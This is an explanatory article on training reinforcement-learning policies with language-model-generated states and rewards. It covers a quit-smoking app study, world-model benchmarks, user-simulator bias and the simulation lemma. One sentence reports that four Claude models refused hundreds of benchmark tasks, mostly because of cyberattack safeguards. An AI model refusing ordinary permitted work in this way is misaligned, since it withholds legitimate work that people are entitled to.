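# Reinforcement learning from transitions and rewards generated by language models: how model error reaches the policy, and how to limit it

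## How a policy is trained on experience that a language model makes up

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and recording how well they turn out. It usually tries them in the real environment or in a simulator that engineers have written. A newer practice replaces the environment with a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The model reads a description of a situation and an action and writes what would happen next, and the program being trained learns from that outcome as if it had occurred. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models for web browsing, coding, tool use and conversation, and dates the field's rapid growth to 2025.

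### One decision in a quit-smoking app

In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot app that prepares smokers and vapers to quit. Every few days it gives them a short activity, such as writing down their reasons for quitting. Between sessions, a human coach can send them a personal feedback message, but coaches have limited time, so the app has to choose who gets one.

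The state is what the app knows about the user when it chooses an action. Here that is three answers: how important preparing to quit is to the user, how confident the user feels about it, and how welcome a coach's message would be. The researchers sorted importance into three levels and the other two answers into two levels each, which makes 12 possible states. The two actions are sending feedback and not sending it. The reward is a score for the immediate result. At the next session the user rates the effort spent on the activity from 0 to 10, and a formula rescales the rating so that the trial's average, 5.74, becomes 0.5 and a 10 becomes 1. A rating of 8 becomes about 0.77.

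By the next session the user's answers may have changed. That move from one state to the next is a transition, and the transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In this app it is a list of 12 entries.

Picking the action with the higher immediate reward would be a poor rule, and the trial's own data show why. Feedback after the latest session barely moved reported effort: the estimated difference was 0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.29. People who had received feedback at some point in the past reported 0.39 points more (0.17 to 0.62). Most of the benefit arrives late, so the app needs a quantity that counts later rewards too. That quantity is the value of a state, the total discounted reward expected from it under a given policy:

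V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed. The trial used 0.85, so a reward ten sessions away counts about a fifth as much as the same reward now. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. Here it is 6.7 sessions, or about three weeks at one session every three days.

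The best action in a state is then the one with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R is the average reward for action a in state s, T is the transition function, and the sum runs over all next states s′. With 12 states, a computer can start from any guess at the values and apply the formula repeatedly until the values converge. This procedure is called value iteration. On the trial's data, it produced a policy that sends feedback in 10 of the 12 states and withholds it where importance is high and either confidence or appreciation of feedback is low.

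*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the Markov decision process as the usual formal setting for reinforcement learning. The process consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor, and it assumes that the present state holds everything relevant about the past. This is a strong assumption to make about people, and Albers and colleagues were unsure whether their three questions capture the delayed effect of feedback.

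### What real samples cost

The calculation needs R and T. In the trial, the data for them came from 679 paid participants over about seven weeks. This produced 2,326 real samples, each recording a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Two psychology students wrote 523 feedback messages at five to ten minutes each, or roughly 44 to 87 hours of work. The data are still sparse where they matter most, because only 465 samples involved feedback, fewer than 40 per state on average.

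Training in a real environment takes money and time, which is one reason to look for a substitute. It is also risky, because a policy that is still learning tries bad actions, and in a health app real people receive them. An agent that practises on a live website may place an order or delete a file, and someone must undo the damage before the next attempt can start from the same state. Li and colleagues give limited or costly access to the real environment as the general reason for training against a language model.

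### How a synthetic sample is made

In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) returned to the feedback trial and three similar studies and tried to replace the participants with language models. The models act as the generator, the component that predicts next states and rewards (many papers call it a world model or a simulator). A synthetic sample has the same four parts as a real one, but the reward and the next state come from the generator.

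The researchers first choose a state and an action. They are then put into a prompt that describes the study from the user's side and includes the user's current answers, a statement that a coach has sent a message, and a question about how much effort the user will spend on the activity. The prompt also specifies the format of the reply. In one example, the imagined user rates importance at 5, confidence at 6 and the prospect of feedback at 4. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, generates written reasoning about each rating and then gives an effort of 8.

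The researchers use a separate prompt for the next state because the models had trouble formatting both answers at once. For a user who starts at importance 0, confidence 3 and appreciation 6, the same model predicts 4, 5 and 7 three days later. Splitting the questions removes any link between how hard a given user tries and how that user's motivation then changes. This doesn't affect the formula above, which uses only the average reward and the probabilities of the next states.

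Next, a program extracts the numbers from the text. Slightly rewording a prompt sometimes drastically changed how well a model kept to the required format, so the researchers had to add code to handle malformed replies. Once the numbers are sorted into the levels that define the states, the record is complete. For their main comparison of policies, the researchers generated 500 samples per action, and they ran everything with ten paraphrases of each prompt.

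Nothing in the stored records marks them as generated, and the remaining steps are ordinary reinforcement learning. For each state and action, the average generated reward serves as R, and the share of generated samples that land in each next state serves as T. A standard algorithm then computes the policy from R and T.

Such a table is impossible when the state is a web page or a conversation history. In these cases the policy is typically a language model too, and training adjusts its parameters to make actions that earned a high reward more probable. The generator still has to supply the next state, and either it or a separate scoring model has to supply the reward.

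### Kinds of generator, and two ways to use one

The simplest generator is a language model with only a prompt. It needs no real samples, but it can draw only on what it learned in its original training. Li and colleagues point out that if the model has not learned how an environment behaves, rewording the prompt will not make up for it.

A developer who has a few real samples can put them in the prompt to steer the model's answer without changing its parameters. Albers and colleagues inserted two to ten samples, drawn at random from those with the same action as the one the model was asked about. In their tests, this mostly improved the predicted transitions but had mixed effects on rewards and policies.

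Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it on recorded transitions until it reproduces them well, which can take a lot of data. Li and colleagues report experiments in which accuracy stopped improving at about 20,000 recorded trajectories (whole sequences of steps) in simple, closed text environments, but was still improving at 70,000 in a simulated shop and at 160,000 in a tool-use environment. A developer with that many real trajectories doesn't have the smoking app's shortage of data, but can still use one fine-tuned generator for many later training runs. The survey also covers language models that write a simulator as ordinary program code, which then computes the transitions. This works where someone can state the rules exactly, which nobody can do for a smoker's motivation.

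Any of these generators can produce a fixed dataset before training begins. The developer can inspect and filter the data, and the cost is known in advance. Alternatively, the generator can run as a simulator during training and respond to each action the policy takes. The policy then learns from rollouts, which are sequences of steps that result from its own choices. DreamGym, a system for training web agents, works this way, with a generator that predicts both next states and rewards.

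The choice hardly matters for the smoking app, because there are only 24 combinations of state and action and a fixed dataset can cover them all. It matters a great deal on the web, where a policy that improves will reach pages that no earlier dataset contains. A simulator can respond to those pages, but this requires running a large model at every step, and the responses may be wrong. Li and colleagues describe simulators drifting away from any real environment as the policy explores states absent from the simulators' training data.

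In either use, the resulting policy need not be final. Albers and colleagues had in mind a warm start, in which an app begins with the policy learned from synthetic samples and keeps learning from real users.

### Bias and noise

Generated samples are easy to produce in large numbers. Training on more of them averages out the language model's random errors but doesn't correct its systematic ones.

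Suppose that users in some state who receive feedback really put in an average effort of 6, and that individual answers scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 2.75, as efforts in the trial did. The generator's answers scatter just as widely, but around 7. The scatter is sampling noise. The gap of one point is model bias, systematic error in the generator's predictions that drawing more samples does not remove. If b is the bias, σ the standard deviation and n the number of samples, the expected squared error of the average is

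b² + σ²/n

With 25 generated answers, the error is 1.30. It falls to 1.02 with 500 and 1.00 with a million, and stays there however many more are added. Real answers have no bias in this example, so their error is 7.56/n, and eight of them give a lower error than a million generated ones. The break-even point, σ²/b², depends heavily on the size of the bias. It is about 30 real answers if the generator is off by half a point, and about 120 if it is off by a quarter.

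A one-point bias would be serious in this app because it would exceed the whole effect that the policy is supposed to learn. In simulations that Albers and colleagues built from the trial's data, always sending feedback eventually raised effort by 0.65 points over never sending it.

Albers and colleagues compared generated reward and transition functions with those from real users and found that the error levelled off at around 200 generated samples per action. Between 40 and 200 real samples per action were enough to beat any number of generated ones. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, hardly affected accuracy, as one would expect if little of the remaining error was noise.

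Paraphrasing the prompt shifted the estimates, so part of the error comes from the wording. Averaging samples from several paraphrases can cancel out that part, but drawing more samples from one prompt cannot. Any error that all the wordings share remains.

### Older models and language models

Learning from a model's predictions is much older than language models. Richard Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) described a program that uses each real step both to improve its behaviour directly and to update a model of what its actions do. The program then practises on hypothetical steps from the model, which Sutton recognised would often be incorrect. Researchers in robot control came to call the problem this causes model bias. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) define it as the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles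 the real environment closely enough, and they trace the concern to 1997 papers including Atkeson and Santamaría's *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate it with a few data points through which many different curves could pass. A program that settles on one curve will make essentially arbitrary predictions away from the points, with full confidence.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen add that model bias is worst when samples are few and there is no useful prior knowledge of the task. A language model seems to supply that knowledge. Cao and colleagues see this as its advantage over older model-based methods, because it has broad knowledge from the start and can apply it to new tasks.

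But prior knowledge can be wrong, so the generator can make errors before anyone has collected real data. The model in a Dyna system starts with no knowledge, so its early mistakes come from missing experience, and more experience in the same place tends to correct them. A language model's mistakes come from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. In the example with an effort of 8, the model's written reasoning treated the coach's message as likely to boost motivation. That is a reasonable thing to learn from text about coaching, but the trial found almost no immediate effect on effort. One reply is weak evidence of a general tendency, but it shows where such an error would come from. If the generator is only prompted, further trials will not correct the error unless someone adds the results to the prompt or uses them to fine-tune the model.

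## What language models get wrong when they predict next states and rewards

A language model's predicted next state may omit earlier changes, break rules that the prompt doesn't state, include invented details, or lack the randomness of the real environment. Its predicted rewards tend to be too high, because it makes success too easy, accepts too many results as successful, or gives credit for an outcome that only looks right. Both predictions also vary with the prompt's wording and fit some groups of people better than others.

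### Checking predictions against a program

To count errors, researchers need to know what would really have happened. They can find out by running the action when the environment is software, but predictions about people require a new experiment. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, had an AI agent work through 191 small software environments, such as a fund-management system and a log-in service. A program executed each function call the agent made and recorded the state before the call, the feedback message and the state afterward. The researchers kept 400 of these calls, from 167 environments.

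The language model under test receives the complete earlier state, the function call and the function's source code. It has to write the feedback message and list every change to the state. A script then applies the listed changes to the earlier state and counts the result as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded state.

When a call changed nothing, all seven models tested, among them GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the state right 99–100% of the time. When it changed something, they managed 10–23%. A larger second set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, shows how fast accuracy falls:

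| Changes to the state | Lowest of seven models | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 81% |
| 2 | 22% | 36% | 39% |
| 3 | 0% | 27% | 30% |
| 4 | 11% | 17% | 19% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 6 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 7 | 6% | 19% | 24% |

With eight or more changes, no model exceeds 10%. In the original set, the large updates that models got right were mostly repetitive, such as blocking consecutive dates in a calendar, which probably explains the partial recovery at seven changes.

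Strict scoring accounts for some of the failures. On a call that checks a one-time password, for example, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that had to change but failed because its clock reading was 34 seconds off. Of the failed predictions with three or more changes, 23–28% involved values that can be obtained only by running the program. Strict scoring doesn't explain most failures, though. Models often leave out side effects. When a failed prediction should have included a new record, such as a log entry, models omitted it in 68–79% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning raised the weakest model's score on state-changing calls from 10% to 19% but changed the other models' scores by less than three points.

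The feedback message is often right even when the state is wrong. In the original set, GLM-5 predicted the message correctly in 90% of the five-change calls but the state in only 2%. A policy that reads only the message gets no sign of the error, and its next step starts from a state the real software would not be in.

### Errors in the next state

Outside a test like this one, the generator seldom receives the full current state. It has to infer the state from the history of the interaction, and it can lose track of earlier changes. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks from programming, business software, games, mathematics and dialogue. The model reads the full history and one final action, then predicts the response, and the correct answer again comes from real execution. In one game, the player had used up a crafting quota eleven turns earlier.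 Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt would succeed, which was plausible from the last action alone, but the real game rejected the attempt.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49.57% of the tasks, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved. Average success was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when the action changed only things it named, and 5.1% when it also changed something it did not name. Average success fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the answer depended on an event more than 40 turns back.

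Those tasks may be hard for reasons other than distance. The gap disappears between tasks built from the same template, though few templates allow that comparison. Many of the long tasks also require the model to keep recomputing a value that the history never prints. In one of them, the value changes repeatedly over 720 turns. Astra calculated the correct value, 89, while Grok 4.6 calculated 262 and then applied every later rule correctly to that wrong number. Most of Astra's lead comes from long tasks that depend on such hidden values, but it still solves only 34.3% of the tasks in which an action changes something unnamed.

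The scoring is strict, because a single wrong value in a long answer fails the whole task. Four Claude models also refused between 668 and 1,309 tasks each, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks. Refusals count as failures, so these models' totals are a poor measure of how well they predict. Patronus AI, which created the benchmark, also makes one of the tested simulators, which came 19th.

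A generator also needs the rules of the environment. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reported the first measurements of this sort, using ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a dataset of steps from 31 text games about science and everyday life. GPT-4 predicted up to 77.1% of the changes that the player's action caused directly, such as a tap turning on, but at most 49.7% of the changes that the environment then made by itself, such as a cup filling under the tap. Without written rules in the prompt, it predicted at most 24.4% of the changes the environment made by itself. For whole steps in which something changed, accuracy never exceeded 59.9%.

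GPT-4 is long out of date, but later models show the same pattern. *RLVR-World* (2025) describes a language model trained on the same dataset that scored 73.57% on steps that change nothing and 33.14% on steps that change something. The table above shows the same split in 2026 models on other tests.

Real websites and desktop programs have their own rules, which rarely appear in a prompt. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, gave three models a screen and an action, then asked them to choose between the true next screen and the most similar-looking screen from the same session. The models chose correctly in 77–86% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then asked for a complete procedure for a task, such as inserting a screenshot into a document at the cursor. Only 50–65% of the procedures matched a reference, as judged by another language model.

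Adding relevant tutorials to the prompt raised that to 85–95%. Part of the gain may come from copying, since the references came from tutorials, and the sample was probably only about 20 tasks, since all the scores are multiples of five. Still, many of the failures seem to have happened because the models didn't know the particular program. The good result on single screens also somewhat overstates how well the models would generate screens, since choosing between two screens is easier than writing one.

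When a model lacks the specific rule, it may apply a general one. In one EnvSimBench call, a user submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them because they treated valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. A fourth rejected them as duplicates entered within one minute, although they were more than eleven days apart. Nothing in the function's code justified either rejection. In another call, the user asked for an analysis of one stock, Toyota, and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a full set of figures for Sony as well. The same model reported that a task was complete when the prompt listed it as in progress. Liu and colleagues think that knowledge of how such software usually behaves overrode the text in the prompt. The smoking app's generator may have made a similar mistake when it treated a coach's message as immediately increasing motivation.

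Real environments are also partly random, and a generator can be too predictable. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives a constructed example in which a language model simulates a coin. The model's probabilities favour heads only slightly, but if the program always takes the most probable word, every toss comes up heads. Sampling from the model's probabilities helps only if they are about right.

Suppose a payment on a real website succeeds 70% of the time. A generator that always writes the most likely outcome makes every payment succeed, so the policy is never trained to handle a declined card. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, warn of the same problem with software tools: agents trained under idealised assumptions act as if calls will succeed immediately, while real services time out or return partial data. The paper sets out a research agenda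 and does not measure the effect.

The closest thing to a measurement of how much generated outcomes vary comes from simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found that 29.0% of real people's messages to a customer-service agent were short, compared with 1.0% when GPT-4o played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while real people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. This is evidence of a narrow style. A direct test would run the generator many times from the same state and compare the spread of outcomes with the real spread.

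### Errors in the reward

Language models apply an explicit scoring rule fairly well. In the text games, GPT-4 correctly predicted the score and whether the game had ended in 92.1% of cases when the prompt included the rules, and in 61.5% when it didn't. Models are also better at comparing two outcomes than at simulating one. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, models picked the more promising of two sequences of screens 84–87% of the time.

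In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) built rewards from a language model's preferences between pairs of observations. Policies trained on these rewards succeeded in web tasks, a word game, a dungeon game and robot control. But language models did poorly at telling the true next observation from a random one. A developer with access to the real environment could therefore use a language model for the reward alone.

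Rewards that depend on people are harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues studied τ-bench, which tests an AI agent on airline and retail customer service, normally with a language model playing the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer on the same 165 tasks with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour: style, how much information a customer gives at a time, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares the customers' ratings of the agent. One group of people scored 92.7 against another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the four models fine-tuned to imitate people scored at most 67.2. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

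On τ-bench, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A fixed rule computes the reward from the final database, so the generator doesn't directly influence it. The extra success comes from the next state, which here is the customer's reply. Simulated customers tend to give all the details at once, stay cooperative and rarely complain. This makes the agent's job easier, so the reward can be too high even when the formula for it is correct.

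Some of these errors count against the policy. The agent succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people, which the researchers put down to weak instruction-following. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the retail tasks with real customers, using GPT-4o as the agent. It succeeded with 39.0% of American participants on tasks that it had solved in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks that it had never solved in simulation. Luck may explain part of the second gap, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent can fail five times at a task it is able to solve. The rejected wildlife sightings are a clearer case of false failure. False failures seem to be uncommon, at least in the tests by Saban and colleagues, where models predicted an error for only 1.21% of the actions that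 really succeeded.

Language models inflate approval more consistently. When GPT-5.1 rated the same customer-service conversations as the participants, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did, or 55% of the scale's range. Its overall score was too high by 18% of the range, but it rated task completion slightly lower than the participants did, by 0.15 points. Rewards based on its satisfaction ratings would therefore be too high, while those based on its completion judgements would be slightly too low.

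A scorer that cannot check the true outcome may also reward an answer for looking right. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), four people rated 100 predicted tool responses and were told to judge them independently of the expected output. They gave an average of 4.75 out of 5 for realism and 4.25 for correctness. Such ratings are hard to interpret without executing the actions. When Saban and colleagues executed the actions, 53% of the wrong answers contained a value that contradicted the real result, and many of them were well formed. The crafting prediction was one of these. The game never made the item, but a scorer given only the predicted success message would have rewarded it.

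Replacing the scorer with a fixed rule doesn't entirely solve this. Participants judged 33% of the conversations that passed τ-bench's rule to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of those that failed it to be successes. The participants may be wrong in some of these cases, since a customer doesn't see the database.

### Wording and social groups

Small changes to the prompt can change the predicted states and rewards. Paraphrasing changed both in the smoking app. In the text games, where the correct answers are known, GPT-4 predicted scores and endings with 92.1% accuracy when given rules that a language model had written from the game's code, but with 81.8% accuracy when given rules written by human experts. With the experts' rules, asking only for changes instead of the full state raised accuracy from 63.5% to 73.9% on steps that changed nothing, but lowered it from 59.9% to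 51.6% on steps that changed something. A developer who chose the format by testing only steps that changed nothing would therefore have made the generator less accurate on the steps that matter.

Prompts that describe the desired behaviour can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings about real customers into a persona for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features of the model's messages became more like people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Changing the model has effects of a similar size. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and measured success rates of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

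A generator may also represent some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 participants for most combinations of age and dialect or country. For each group, they measured the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged over six levels of task difficulty. The gap was 11.7 percentage points for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but the second rate comes from only 22 people.

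Among 18- to 34-year-olds, the gap between simulated and real success was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences in the agent's success between countries were not statistically significant, so there is stronger evidence for differences by dialect within the United States than for differences by nationality.

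The researchers had removed identity cues from the task instructions, so the same default customer represented every group. Any luck in sorting the tasks affected all the groups alike, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them. A policy trained against this customer would rarely encounter the kinds of conversations in which it serves some real people worst. Describing a particular speaker in the prompt could help, but the researchers cite earlier studies in which demographic descriptions gave mixed results and sometimes relied on harmful stereotypes.

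### Why average accuracy is a poor summary

The share of single steps that the generator predicts correctly is a poor summary of these errors, because it depends heavily on which steps the test contains. Qwen3.5 scored 42.3% overall on EnvSimBench, where three quarters of the calls change the state. It was right on 100% of the calls that change nothing and 23% of the others. If only one call in ten changed the state, as might happen when an agent mostly reads, the same model would score 92%.

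Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, so it can rank a generator higher even if it is worse for training. For example, one generator of an online shop might get 90% of steps right, with all its errors in the wording of advertisements, which affects no decision. Another might get 99% right but predict a confirmed order when the policy presses "buy" without choosing a size, where the real shop shows an error. A policy trained with the first generator learns to choose a size, but one trained with the second can learn to skip that step and will then fail on every order that needs a size.

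A generator with too little randomness can even score higher on accuracy. In the example of the payment that goes through 70% of the time, a generator that always predicts success is right 70% of the time. One that reproduces the true odds, predicting success 70% of the time and failure 30%, is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The second generator is still better for training, because the policy encounters failures as often as it would in reality.

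Measures of similar wording can also give a high score to a prediction that misleads the policy. *MemWM* (2026) gives the example of a kitchen with a clean mug on the countertop and an apple in the fridge. If a prediction swaps the two objects, nearly every word is still correct, but a policy looking for the mug will open the fridge. Requiring identical text is too strict, because a harmless paraphrase scores zero. The paper proposes extracting facts from the predicted and actual texts, such as locations, prices and whether a door is open, and scoring those. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide which facts matter.

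Another approach is to measure the usefulness of predictions separately from their accuracy. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) reports both the accuracy of predicted observations and the reward that an agent earns when it uses them to choose among five candidate actions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), researchers trained agents to predict their next observation but gave some of them mismatched observations as training targets. This cut prediction accuracy by 15.3–61.6% compared with training on the true observations, yet the agents kept much of their improvement at the tasks, apparently because they considered more actions and repeated themselves less. The experiment didn't test policies that learn from a generator's samples, but it shows that better task performance needn't come from better predictions.

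A more direct check is to try the actions an agent chose in the generator in the real environment. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), an agent attempts each task once in the real environment and once in the generator. The researchers then replay the actions from the generator in the real environment and divide the replay's success rate by that of the first real attempt. A ratio near 1 means that the generator's errors, however many there were, did little harm to the agent's decisions. The ratio applies only to the agent tested, because further training in the generator could lead to actions that expose other errors.

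## How a prediction error becomes a wrong decision

A generator's errors reach the policy through the estimates of value. Training favours the action with the higher estimated value, so a wrong prediction does harm when it causes a worse action to be ranked above a better one. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on how far an error can shift a value, but the bound is often too high to be useful, and a shift in value may not change any decision.

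### An app that pushes its users

In a simple example, an app's user is either engaged or disengaged. At each step, the app either pushes the user, for instance with an extra reminder, or leaves them alone. An engaged user yields a reward of 1.2 if pushed and 1 if left alone, and disengages with probability 0.3 after a push and 0.1 otherwise. A disengaged user yields no reward and re-engages with probability 0.2 under either action. The generator predicts all of this correctly, except that it gives a disengagement probability of 0.1 for both actions. The discount factor is 0.9.

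The action makes no difference to a disengaged user, so it is enough to compare always pushing with never pushing. Write r for the reward from an engaged user and p for the chance that this user disengages. Each state then has one equation:

V(engaged) = r + 0.9 [(1 − p) V(engaged) + p V(disengaged)]

V(disengaged) = 0.9 [0.2 V(engaged) + 0.8 V(disengaged)]

From the equation for the disengaged state, V(disengaged) is 0.643 times V(engaged). Putting that into the other equation gives

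V(engaged) = r / (0.1 + 0.321p)

| Policy | Chance of disengaging | Value when engaged | Value when disengaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never push (truth and generator) | 0.1 | 7.57 | 4.86 |
| Always push (generator) | 0.1 | 9.08 | 5.84 |
| Always push (truth) | 0.3 | 6.11 | 3.93 |

A policy trained on the generator's samples will push, because the predicted return is 9.08 for pushing and 7.57 for leaving users alone. In reality, pushing earns 6.11, which is 1.46 less than leaving users alone. The error comes from bias in the model, so training on a million more synthetic samples would lead to the same policy.

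A single push earns an extra 0.2 immediately but raises the chance that the user disengages by 0.2. If the app then goes back to leaving users alone, a disengaged user is worth 2.70 less than an engaged one, so the push reduces future reward by 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.70 = 0.49. The loss arises because the generator reproduces the immediate gain but leaves out this reduction.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original lemma to establish how accurate their algorithm's model had to be. The algorithm explores an unknown environment, estimates a model from what it has seen and plans with that model. Under the lemma, each reward and transition probability in the model can be off by an amount proportional to (ε/NHG)², where ε is the tolerable error in value, N the number of states, H the number of steps that matter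 and G the largest total reward over those steps. Halving the tolerable error in value cuts the allowed error in the model to a quarter and, by their count, requires 16 times as many visits to each state.

Later papers turned the lemma into a direct bound on the error in value. For a fixed policy, R and T are the true average reward and transition function, and R̂ and T̂ are the generator's versions. ε_R is the largest reward error for any state and action. ε_P is the largest transition error, measured as the share of probability that the generator puts on the wrong next states (the total variation distance). In the push example, ε_R is 0 and ε_P is 0.2. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so no value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ).

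The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and it holds in the real environment and in the generator:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R̂(s) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract γ Σ T̂(s′ | s) V(s′):

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [T(s′ | s) − T̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

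The difference in rewards is at most ε_R. Moving a share ε_P of the probability from one state to another changes the average value by at most ε_P times the gap between the best and worst states, which is at most R_max/(1 − γ). What remains is an average of the value errors at the next states, and it cannot exceed Δ, the largest value error anywhere. So

Δ ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P R_max/(1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

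Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ R_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²

The reward error is multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because the reward can be wrong at every step. The transition error is multiplied by the effective horizon twice, because a transition can also be wrong at every step, and each wrong transition puts the user in the wrong state, which can affect up to a whole horizon of future reward. In the quit-smoking app, with a discount factor of 0.85 and rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of 0.1 can shift a value by at most 0.67. A transition error of 0.1 can shift it by up to 3.8, when the highest possible value is 6.7.

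Dividing the transition part of the bound by the highest possible value gives γε_P/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of wrong transitions to expect within the effective horizon. When this number exceeds 1, the bound is larger than any error that could occur. In the push example it is 1.8, because the bound is 21.6 and the highest possible value is 12. The actual error is 2.97.

### Where the slack comes from

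Some of the slack is double counting. The derivation lets the generator misplace a fresh 20% of the probability at every step, so after six steps it has misplaced 120%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the true and predicted distributions over states still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_P)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero but never falls below it. Their bound is

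Δ ≤ R_max/(1 − γ) − (R_max − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P))

For the push example, the bound is 7.71. No tighter bound is possible from these quantities alone, because Lobel and Parr construct two environments whose values differ by exactly this much. The policy stays in a rewarding state forever in one environment, but in the other it eventually moves to a worthless state and stays there.

A variant of the app behaves in the same way. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and users never leave an app that doesn't push them, so leaving them alone is worth 100. Each push earns 1.2, but 1% of pushes make the user uninstall the app for good, and the generator doesn't predict this. Under its predictions, always pushing is worth 120, but the true value is 60.3. The error of 59.7 is the largest that the tight bound allows. The policy always pushes and earns 40% less reward than it could have, although the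 generator is wrong about only 1% of pushes.

Generators do reach that level of accuracy in simple settings. In *From Word to World* (2025), fine-tuned open models predicted 99% of next states correctly in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. That average doesn't show whether the errors in the other 1% were misplaced, unimportant objects or the equivalent of uninstalls.

The rest of the slack in the original example comes from treating every wrong transition as a disaster. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a university lecture, gives the lemma as an exact equation. When the rewards are right, the value error is γ times a sum over states. Each state contributes the one-step error in the expected value of the next state, multiplied by the discounted number of visits that the policy makes to the state in the generator. A policy that always pushes makes 7.57 discounted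 visits to the engaged state. The generator misplaces 0.2 of the probability there, and the two states really differ in value by 2.18 under this policy, so the error is

0.9 × 0.2 × 2.18 × 7.57 = 2.97

The standard bound uses the same formula with the worst possible numbers, 12 in place of 2.18 and 10 in place of 7.57.

An error in a state that the policy never visits therefore contributes nothing. Two recent versions of the lemma use this. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) replaces the largest transition error with an average. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, weight each error by how often the agent meets it in the real environment. Their language model simulates two workers and the shops of Cairo for an agent that has to get desk lamps built. They derived the bound to justify building the simulation from a real attempt at the same job, since a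 simulation only has to be accurate in the situations that its agent reaches. They did not estimate the one-step errors, so they could not calculate a value for the bound.

### When an error reverses a decision

Even the exact value error isn't enough to tell whether the policy is wrong. In the push example, the app pushes only if the generator's estimate of the value of pushing is above 7.57, which requires a predicted risk below about 0.18. The true risk is 0.3, which gives a true value of 6.11. If the generator predicts a risk of 0.9, its estimate is 3.08, which is further from the true value than the original estimate of 9.08. The policy is still the best one, because 3.08 and 6.11 are both below 7.57. If the generator predicts 0.17, its estimate is much closer to the true value but above 7.57, so the app pushes when it shouldn't.

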